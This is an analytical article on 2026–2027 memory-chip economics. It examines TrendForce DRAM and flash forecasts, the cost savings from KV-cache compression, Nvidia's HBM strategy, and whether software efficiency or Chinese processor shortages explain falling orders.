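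| | Total | Memory | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 198 | 93 | 105 |
| 2027 | 297 | 202 | 95 |

Spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and the processors apart from their memory, would fall by about 9%. Such a fall is hard to believe of companies that say they are short of computing capacity. TrendForce published the forecast in August. By November it expected memory prices to rise more slowly, so the 68% is probably too high, though even the 47% for 2026 is remarkable.

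It also changes the break-even calculation for the rebound effect, whose example assumed that memory was half the cost of serving a query. If memory's share is 47%, the price elasticity of AI use would have to be about 2.3 for total memory demand to recover. At 68%, it would have to be about 1.5, which is still above the best estimate of 1.11. Memory's share of all costs is also lower than its share of capital spending, which raises the elasticity needed.

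The uncompressed cache for one 128,000-token conversation with Llama-3-70B takes up 42 GB. At late November's spot price, that much DDR5 costs about $1,270. At 3 bits per number, the cache takes up 8 GB, or about $240 worth of chips. An operator that stores 100,000 such caches in server DRAM could avoid buying $100 million worth of memory by compressing them. That would pay for a lot of engineering, but compression would be much less attractive if DRAM cost a quarter as much.

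Compression saves far less money when the cache is stored in flash. A 512-gigabit flash chip cost $13.79 on 23 November, or about 22 cents per gigabyte, so the same 42 GB cache takes up $9 worth of flash and compressing it saves about $7. The high price of DRAM therefore gives operators a reason to shrink their caches or to move idle ones to SSDs. If they move them, expensive DRAM raises demand for flash.

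Some buyers may run out of money. Some cloud providers spent more cash in 2026 than their businesses brought in, according to a TrendForce release carried by the Indonesian news site Tirto. TrendForce says a key uncertainty for 2027 is whether expensive memory will make them buy less. Such cuts would reduce memory orders even if software did not improve, though they would also push engineers to look for improvements.

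### Nvidia's case for using HBM sparingly

Nvidia described its own response to the shortage in a November post by Elmeleegy, who wrote that supply was tight and prices were rising, and expected both to continue in the near term. Elmeleegy reported a gain of up to thirtyfold in agent work per dollar with only 3% more HBM per processor.

Elmeleegy argues that adding HBM eventually stops helping. Each extra user whose cache fits into memory also takes a share of the bandwidth. Once the processor can't read the caches fast enough to serve everyone, additional capacity goes unused but still costs money and draws power. Nvidia's remedy is to shrink the data in HBM and move some of it elsewhere. It stores the model's weights and the KV cache in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, instead of FP8. It spreads one model's weights over as many as 72 processors, so that each has more room for caches. While an agent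 waits for a tool to finish, its cache can move to memory attached to the CPU or to a shared storage system that Nvidia calls CMX.

The weights matter most here because TurboQuant does not compress them. Elmeleegy names half a dozen recent models, including ones from Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, whose developers have released 4-bit versions. Compressing weights to 4 bits is therefore further along in adoption than TurboQuant was in the spring.

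Nvidia has an interest in this account because it sells the systems that deliver the savings, including the storage, and buys the HBM that goes into them. Elmeleegy also does not say how much of the thirtyfold gain comes from memory and how much comes from faster processors and networks.

Nvidia also has a simpler reason to use HBM sparingly. HBM is scarce, so the amount Nvidia can get limits how many processors it can sell. If it had put 50% more HBM beside each Rubin processor, the same supply would have been enough for only two thirds as many. Using less per processor therefore lets Nvidia sell more processors without reducing its HBM orders. Optimists had predicted that operators would respond to TurboQuant in a similar way, by doing more with the same memory. If HBM were plentiful, using less per processor would reduce Nvidia's orders.

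### The forecast cut of 25 November

On 25 November TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, in a release that TechPowerUp reprinted as *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*. Both would still be records, 69% and 29% higher than in 2026. The cut looks small compared with the increases before it.

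| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce before May, all memory | $552 billion | $843 billion |
| TrendForce in May, DRAM only | $619 billion | $903 billion |
| Gartner in August, all memory | $837 billion | $1,076 billion |
| TrendForce in November, DRAM only | $680 billion | $1,150 billion |
| TrendForce in November, all memory | $1,005 billion | $1,569 billion |

The oldest of these forecasts is from I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*, and the November figures for 2026 are calculated from TrendForce's growth rates. Even after the cut, TrendForce's forecast for 2027 revenue is almost twice its oldest one and nearly 50% higher than Gartner's.

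TrendForce says the changes in both markets began when Chinese cloud providers reduced their orders for 2027 because they could not get enough AI processors. Evertiq, reporting on an earlier TrendForce release, also cites large inventories and fierce competition over token prices, and 권 adds that the companies were slow to make money from AI. The markets for the two kinds of chip then developed very differently.

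Early in the fourth quarter, some Chinese companies began buying less server DRAM outside long-term contracts. North American cloud providers were waiting for more supply and quickly bought what the Chinese companies gave up, so total demand in bits stayed on course. The shortage continues, and TrendForce expects prices to rise by less each quarter and possibly level off in the second half of 2027.

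Flash had no such queue, so when Chinese companies cut their SSD orders in the middle of the quarter, additional American orders did not make up for the cuts. Supply is also growing quickly, and TrendForce expects makers to raise investment by 27% in 2027 and produce 25 to 30% more bits. The Chinese maker YMTC had 14% of global shipments in the second quarter and has become more flexible on price. Spot prices had fallen by more than 20% by mid-November as distributors tried to clear their stocks. TrendForce expects contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2027.

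TrendForce changed its view quickly. At the start of October it expected NAND contract prices to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter and price rises for data-centre SSDs to accelerate. By 19 November it had lowered the NAND forecast to 8–13%. Its forecast for 2027 of 29% revenue growth on 25–30% more bits implies that the average price of flash will be about the same as in 2026, with prices starting the year high and then declining. It expects a surplus because supply will grow faster than purchases, not because customers will buy fewer bits.

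### Flash and the March predictions

In March Jake Silverman of Bloomberg Intelligence predicted that TurboQuant would hurt flash more than HBM in the long run. Eight months later flash was heading for a surplus and DRAM was not. He was right about which market would be weaker, but TrendForce does not list compression among its reasons, and most of the reasons it gives are unrelated to compression.

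In July, before DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, TrendForce (2026) forecast that the flash shortage would ease in the second half of 2027 because of growing output and weak sales of phones and PCs. The Chinese cuts brought the easing forward by about half a year.

Compression could still explain part of those cuts. Chinese cloud companies probably use DeepSeek's models, and V4.1-Flash reduced the SSD storage for caches to an eighth. The orders fell about two months after the model's release. A company that adopted it might find that its existing SSDs were enough for a long time, which would look like high inventory. Competition over token prices also gives companies a reason to choose models that are cheap to run.

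The shortage of processors explains the pattern better, though. Operators buy DRAM and SSDs for servers that also hold AI processors, and without the processors they need less of both. Chinese companies cut their orders for both, starting with DRAM. If V4.1-Flash were the main cause, SSD orders should have fallen first and DRAM orders should have held up, because it mainly saves SSD storage and even moves some data into server DRAM. The shortage is also consistent with the requests for DRAM until 2035, since a company may have no use for extra memory in 2027 and still worry about later years.

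American companies offer a rough comparison. They had access to the same savings, because DeepSeek published its design and anyone could download the model, but they had no comparable difficulty buying processors. They raised their forecasts for 2027. However, they mostly run other models and may have gained less from DeepSeek's work. TrendForce thinks the depth of the downturn depends partly on how fast Chinese companies use up their stocks and on whether China relaxes its restrictions on buying foreign processors. If the processors arrive in 2027 and SSD orders stay low, compression would become a much better explanation.

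### How a real effect could stay hidden

None of these figures shows what prices and orders would have been without compression. Compression could still have had a substantial effect, because the shortage was small when measured in bits. TrendForce estimated that the supply of DRAM in 2026 fell short of demand by 1 to 2%, according to the release carried by Tirto. At SK Hynix's growth rate of about 25% a year, that is roughly two to five weeks of growth in demand. Prices more than tripled during the shortage, but a modest improvement in software might have closed the gap for a month.

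If compression had reduced demand for DRAM by 2% in 2026, the makers would still have sold the same number of chips, but at a lower price. If buyers also responded weakly to price in the short run, with an elasticity of 0.2, the price would have had to fall by about 10% for other customers to take the spare chips. The makers would have lost roughly $70 billion on annual revenue of $680 billion. The average price would still have risen to 3.5 times its 2025 level, instead of 3.9 times, and the results would have shown a record year in either case.

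Both the elasticity of 0.2 and the 2% are assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.5, the loss would be about 4%. By the same method, if cheaper inference had caused a rebound that raised demand for DRAM by 2%, the price would have been about 10% lower without that rebound, and the published figures would again look the same.

DRAM prices and efforts to save memory both increased in 2026, but this doesn't show that efficiency raises demand and with it the price. High prices also encourage compression, so the price increase may have come first and prompted engineers to save memory.
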